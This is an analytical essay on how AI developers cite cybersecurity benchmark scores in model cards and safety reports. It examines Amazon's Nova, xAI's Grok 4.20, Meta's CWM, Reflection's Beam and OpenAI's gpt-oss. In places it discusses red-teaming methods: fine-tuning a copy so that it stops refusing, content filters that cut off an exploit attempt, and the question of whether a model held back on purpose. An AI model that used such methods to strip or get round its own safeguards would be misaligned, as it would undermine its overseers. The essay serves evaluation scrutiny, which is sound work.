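Developers publish scores on cybersecurity questions in model cards and safety reports, usually next to some hands-on results and a verdict on cyber risk. Few explain how the score affected their verdict, but a reader can find out by checking which result the developer cites for it. In recent reports from Amazon and xAI, the models did well on the questions and the developers still judged the cyber risk acceptable, so they must have based that judgment on something else.

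### Amazon's Nova reports

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's tests of one of its reasoning models. A model reaches Amazon's critical threshold for cyber if it lets a non-expert find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities beyond what public tools and research already allow. Nova 2.0 Lite scored above 85 per cent on CyberMetric and on SECURE-CWET, the part of SECURE that covers types of software weakness. Amazon's earlier flagship models scored about the same or slightly lower.

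It was reasonable for Amazon not to treat these scores as a sign of danger, since GPT-4o scored about 89 per cent on CyberMetric in 2024. Amazon then tested the model on Cybench and manually on Hack The Box, and its conclusion that the model is below the threshold depends on those hands-on results.

On Cybench, the model gained 7.5 per cent over Nova 1.0 Pro, which probably means it solved three more of the 40 tasks. Most of the improvement came on easy tasks. Amazon ran Cybench in guided mode, which breaks each task into smaller questions, so the result isn't comparable with xAI's unguided scores. At a success rate of 20 per cent, the standard error on 40 tasks is more than 6 points, so a gain of three tasks is weak evidence both that the model improved and that the improvement was small.

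Krishna and colleagues also read the records of individual attempts. In one, the model found a flaw in how a program handled text but never turned it into a working exploit. In a web challenge with access controls, they describe the model as "focusing on legitimate assessment rather than pursuing aggressive exploitation methods". Amazon doesn't establish whether the model couldn't get past the controls or chose not to try. Inability would be evidence of low capability, but if the model chose not to try, an attacker with a better prompt might get a different result.

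In the manual tests, the model worked first alone, then with extra context on the scenarios it had failed, and finally with a human tester. Amazon reports that the model's performance "did not cross the critical threshold", but does not say how many machines it broke into or what result would have crossed the threshold. Amazon also reports a marginal improvement in cloud security, "within 10% of human baseline". This could mean that testers with the model did at most 10 per cent better than people without it or, much more worryingly, that the model came within 10 per cent of human performance.

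The conclusion and the threshold also concern different people. Amazon found no material help for "moderately skilled actors", but the threshold is about non-experts. To test the threshold directly, Amazon would have to give the model to non-experts and compare them with a group that didn't have it. It commissioned a study of this kind, with nearly 800 participants, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The study found that the model improved the planning of radiological attacks, and Amazon added safeguards in response. Amazon names outside reviewers for weapons and for automated AI research, but not for cyber.

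The previous year's report makes a similar argument. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) found that Nova Premier knew more about security than its predecessor but solved no more capture-the-flag challenges, and concluded that greater knowledge "did not translate into a higher capacity to execute real-world attacks". But they gave the model only one response per challenge, and in at least one challenge Amazon's content filters blocked it before it could write the exploit it had planned. They suspected that safety training, rather than a lack of skill, explained some of the other unfinished attempts. The unchanged solve rate therefore partly measured Amazon's safeguards, although the threshold is about capability.

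METR, which reviewed Nova Premier's tests on automated AI research, found that filters had been on during some of them and recommended rerunning those without safeguards. That would be good advice for the cyber tests too. The 2026 tests were more thorough, particularly the manual ones, but Amazon still doesn't state whether it turned the filters off for cyber. It concludes overall that Nova 2.0 Lite is safe with its current safeguards, which is a weaker claim than that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

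### Grok 4.20 and "the current frontier"

xAI's April 2026 model card for Grok 4.20 reports scores of 91 per cent on WMDP-Cyber and 53 per cent on Cybench, but its text on cybersecurity discusses only Cybench. In that text, xAI writes that the model "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" and concludes that it doesn't substantially increase cyber risk.

The comparison shows at most that some other model, which xAI doesn't name, does as well on 40 tasks. Whether attackers gain anything from Grok 4.20 depends on whether they can use the other model for attacks, and they may not be able to if it is a closed model with strong safeguards. xAI says in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that it relies on its basic refusal policy to prevent cyber misuse. Yet according to the April card, Grok 4.20 complied with 30 per cent of the requests in AgentHarm, a test that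 asks models to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime.

The comparison also gets easier to pass as other companies release better models. In late 2026, a developer could truthfully apply xAI's sentence to a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High. Once the best model solves all 40 tasks, no later model can exceed it, so every release passes.

Developers often consider marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what is already available. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a paper on OpenAI's open-weight models, warns that a series of releases could push the frontier to high or critical levels without any single release making a clear jump, and recommends considering absolute risk as well.

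xAI has used a better comparison. Its 2025 framework cites outside tests in which models had to chain many exploits together, and concludes that xAI's models were below the ability of a human professional. Human ability changes slowly, so this comparison would still mean something a year later. But the framework sets no numerical limit for cyber. It does set limits for answering restricted chemistry and biology queries (fewer than one in 20) and for dishonesty on a test called MASK (less than half the time), and xAI says it plans to add others.

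xAI tested Grok 4.20's cyber skills before adding safeguards, but only in single-agent mode, although it also offers a mode in which several copies work together. The 53 per cent may therefore understate what a customer can get from the product.

### When a low score is the reassurance

A search found no developer that based a cyber verdict on a low knowledge score alone. Developers might be tempted to cite a low score on security questions as reassurance about small models, open-weight models and models with filtered training data. The search found one such statement about cyber, and that developer also ran hands-on tests. It found four about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge.

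Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses a knowledge score as part of its cyber risk assessment of Code World Model (CWM), a fairly small open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta compared CWM with three other open-weight models and wrote that its WMDP-Cyber performance was "at or below that of peer open-source models". Meta cited this result and three hands-on tests to support a "moderate" risk rating, and published the weights.

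| Model | WMDP-Cyber (%) | Cybench, tasks solved of 40 | Hack The Box, average steps completed (%) | Exploits written, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5 | 7 | 54.2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0 | 10 | 53.7 | 2 |
| CWM | 63.6 | 10 | 41.0 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4 | 11 | 41.9 | 2 |

Llama 4 Maverick came first on the knowledge questions and last on Cybench, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did the reverse. The correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.79. If Meta had published only the knowledge scores, gpt-oss-120b would have looked the least dangerous of the four models. Four models are too few to show that knowledge scores are misleading in general, and the gap between first and last on Cybench is only four tasks.

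The knowledge scores do correlate strongly with the Hack The Box column (0.96), probably because of how Meta ran that test. Meta told the agent what types of vulnerability were present, and when the agent failed a step, Meta gave it the answer and let it try the next one, so each step was rather like a separate question. None of the models took over any of the ten machines.

The hands-on tests make Meta's conclusion reasonable for CWM as released, but an attacker can retrain the published weights. Meta didn't test for this because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is risky because anyone can download the model. Meta says it intends to include malicious fine-tuning in future evaluations.

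The other four statements are about different fields:

- *Gemini* (2023) reports that multiple-choice results suggested the models were unlikely to provide information leading to catastrophic harm from biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- *Gemma 2* (2024) describes the knowledge of Google's open-weight models about such weapons as "low".
- *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) uses the same word about the next generation.
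- Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, an open-weight model, "displays limited WMDP-related capabilities at 62.4% accuracy" in chemistry.

Calling Beam's score "limited" understates it. Beam was near the bottom of the models that Reflection AI compared, which scored between 58.6 and 78.2 per cent, but even the lowest of those scores is above the human baseline of 43 per cent that xAI's card gives for the same chemistry questions. Reflection AI also marked the answers by the probability the model gave each answer letter. This method doesn't let the model reason before answering, so it may understate the knowledge of a model trained to reason at length.

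Google and Reflection used hands-on tests for cyber. Google ran capture-the-flag challenges on the first Gemini models and on Gemma 2, and Reflection gave Beam 50 private challenges from Irregular. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains that the weapons questions cover information that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for severe harm, so a model that can't answer them is less likely to be able to cause it. That argument is harder to make in cyber, where an agent can pick up facts during the attack. Hands-on tests are also much easier to automate for hacking than for laboratory work, so developers have less need for a substitute.

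Beam is also the closest example of a model with filtered training data. Reflection says it excluded exploit collections, malware source code and other operational material. This filtering would make a low score on security questions hard to interpret. Reflection bases its cyber verdict on the Irregular challenges instead, where Beam solved nine of 14 easy tasks, about half of the 21 medium ones, and more of the hard ones than all but one of the models compared. Reflection still rates the risk "Limited", but it defines that rating by comparison with similar open-weight models, so "Limited" does not mean that the model can do little.

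Unlearning makes a low score just as hard to interpret. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a method that cut the WMDP-Cyber score of Gemma 2 9B from 58 to 37 per cent. The researchers judged that 20 of 128 sampled questions didn't test dangerous knowledge. They estimated that a model that had lost all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else would still score about 30 per cent. If a developer reports a score between 30 and 40 per cent, a reader needs to know whether the model is generally weak or has unlearned this material.

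*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) raises the possibility that evaluations are better at warning of possible danger than at providing the assurance needed for an open-weight release. The evidence on knowledge tests supports this concern. A high score is a reason to test further, but none of these documents shows that a low score is enough to justify publishing a model's weights.

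### Outside reviews and developers' replies

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a sounder procedure. Although the larger model scored below OpenAI's indicative thresholds on the automated tests, OpenAI tested it further because it was going to publish the weights. It trained a copy not to refuse requests, then trained that copy further on capture-the-flag challenges. The copy's success rate on professional-level challenges was 3 percentage points lower than that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model below High. No model completed any of the five cyber-range scenarios, even with hints. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached High, but said the challenge results were probably lower bounds.

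METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the fine-tuning method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent, and explained why it rejected the other three urgent ones. One of those three was to use stronger agent software across all the tests, which OpenAI said it had tried in part and expected to bring little further gain. Readers can see both the recommendation and OpenAI's reply, and judge the reply for themselves.

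xAI offered much less when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. xAI didn't answer questions from Fortune, which published the article. It released a model card with scores in August, after the model was already in use.

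*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review, also assesses the policies behind these documents. It scores one developer at 10 per cent on how well it states its risk tolerance in numbers. That developer sets its cyber threshold at a model "effective at real-world cyberoffense operations" and attaches no probability to it. No test score can settle whether a model meets that threshold until the developer defines "effective".

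### What developers have to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may omit trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

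In its framework, xAI quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it includes expert-level help from a model, but for cyber it covers attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. Advice to a human hacker, which is the kind of help a knowledge test comes closest to measuring, seems to fall outside the cyber part of the definition.

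Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers that have signed the safety chapter send full model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. Where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, they also publish summaries that broadly describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. They need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Neither the code nor the California law requires developers to publish individual benchmark scores or the cut-offs they used.

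Outsiders can run some tests. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades models on the kinds of risk the code covers. One of its cyber tests rates replies on a scale from flat refusal to complete working code, so a model that has the skill may still get a good grade by refusing.

### Questions to ask about a published score

1. **Which version did the developer test, and with what tools?** Amazon calls its Nova 2.0 Lite results indicative for Nova Act, an agent product that uses a custom version of the model. The custom version could do better as an agent, so the results are weaker evidence about it.
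2. **How did the developer mark the answers?** *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses letter probabilities, as Reflection did, so that refusals don't lower the score. Readers should also check which direction is worse, since some evaluators turn WMDP scores around so that a correct answer counts against the model.
3. **What cut-off did the developer set beforehand?** *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends numerical warning levels, including a safety score of 0.6 on Cybench, where a lower score means more risk. A reader can check a result against a number like that, but not against "limited" or "moderate".
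4. **What do other models score?** The best models show whether the test is saturated, but the more useful comparison is with the weakest model known to have reached the capability threshold.
5. **Did a hands-on test follow?** If so, the reader should judge the conclusion by that test, including the number of attempts, whether the model had hints, and whether the safeguards were off.
6. **What result would have changed the conclusion?** If the developer can't name one, the test had no influence on the decision.

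The table applies some of these questions to the cyber sections of five documents.

| Model | Score on security questions | What the cyber conclusion rests on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2.0 Lite | Above 85% on two sets | Manual tests on Hack The Box | No success rates and no stated pass mark |
| Grok 4.20 | 91% on WMDP-Cyber | Cybench score compared with "the current frontier" | Comparison model not named |
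| CWM | 63.6% on WMDP-Cyber | Comparison with three open-weight models on four tests | No malicious fine-tuning |
| gpt-oss-120b | None cited for the conclusion | Hands-on tests after adversarial fine-tuning | Results are probably lower bounds |
| Beam | None cited for the conclusion | 50 hands-on challenges, compared with other open-weight models | No fixed level of ability that would count as dangerous |

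### Rewriting a weak statement

Suppose an invented developer publishes the weights of a small model called Larch 2 with this statement:

> Larch 2 scored 58 per cent on a leading cybersecurity benchmark, far below frontier models. We therefore consider its cyber risk to be low.

The developer doesn't name the benchmark or say whether the model refused any questions. It compares the model with the frontier instead of with a dangerous level of ability, and it treats a knowledge score as proof of what the model can't do. A sound version needs more testing as well as better wording:

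> We tested a copy of Larch 2 that we had trained not to refuse. It scored 58 per cent on WMDP-Cyber without tools, below the 65 per cent cut-off we had set in advance for sending a model to specialists. We did not rely on this score, because anyone can retrain published weights. We trained the copy further on security challenges, gave it a command line and an offline library of manuals, and ran Cybench without hints, with ten attempts at each task. It solved three of the 40 tasks, fewer than the eight at which we had decided in advance to call in outside specialists. We conclude that Larch 2 is below our High threshold. Better agent software has helped similar models solve about one more task every six months, so we expect this conclusion to hold for about two and a half years. We cannot withdraw the weights after that. We have not tested Larch 2 working together with a stronger model.

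The developer now states which results would have led to more testing, and others can repeat the Cybench runs. The conclusion could still be wrong, for example if the warning level of eight tasks is too high, but critics can dispute that number.

If the developer has run only the questions, it should make a much smaller claim:

> Larch 2 scored 58 per cent on WMDP-Cyber, below our cut-off of 65 per cent, so we did not run hands-on tests. We do not know whether it reaches our High threshold.
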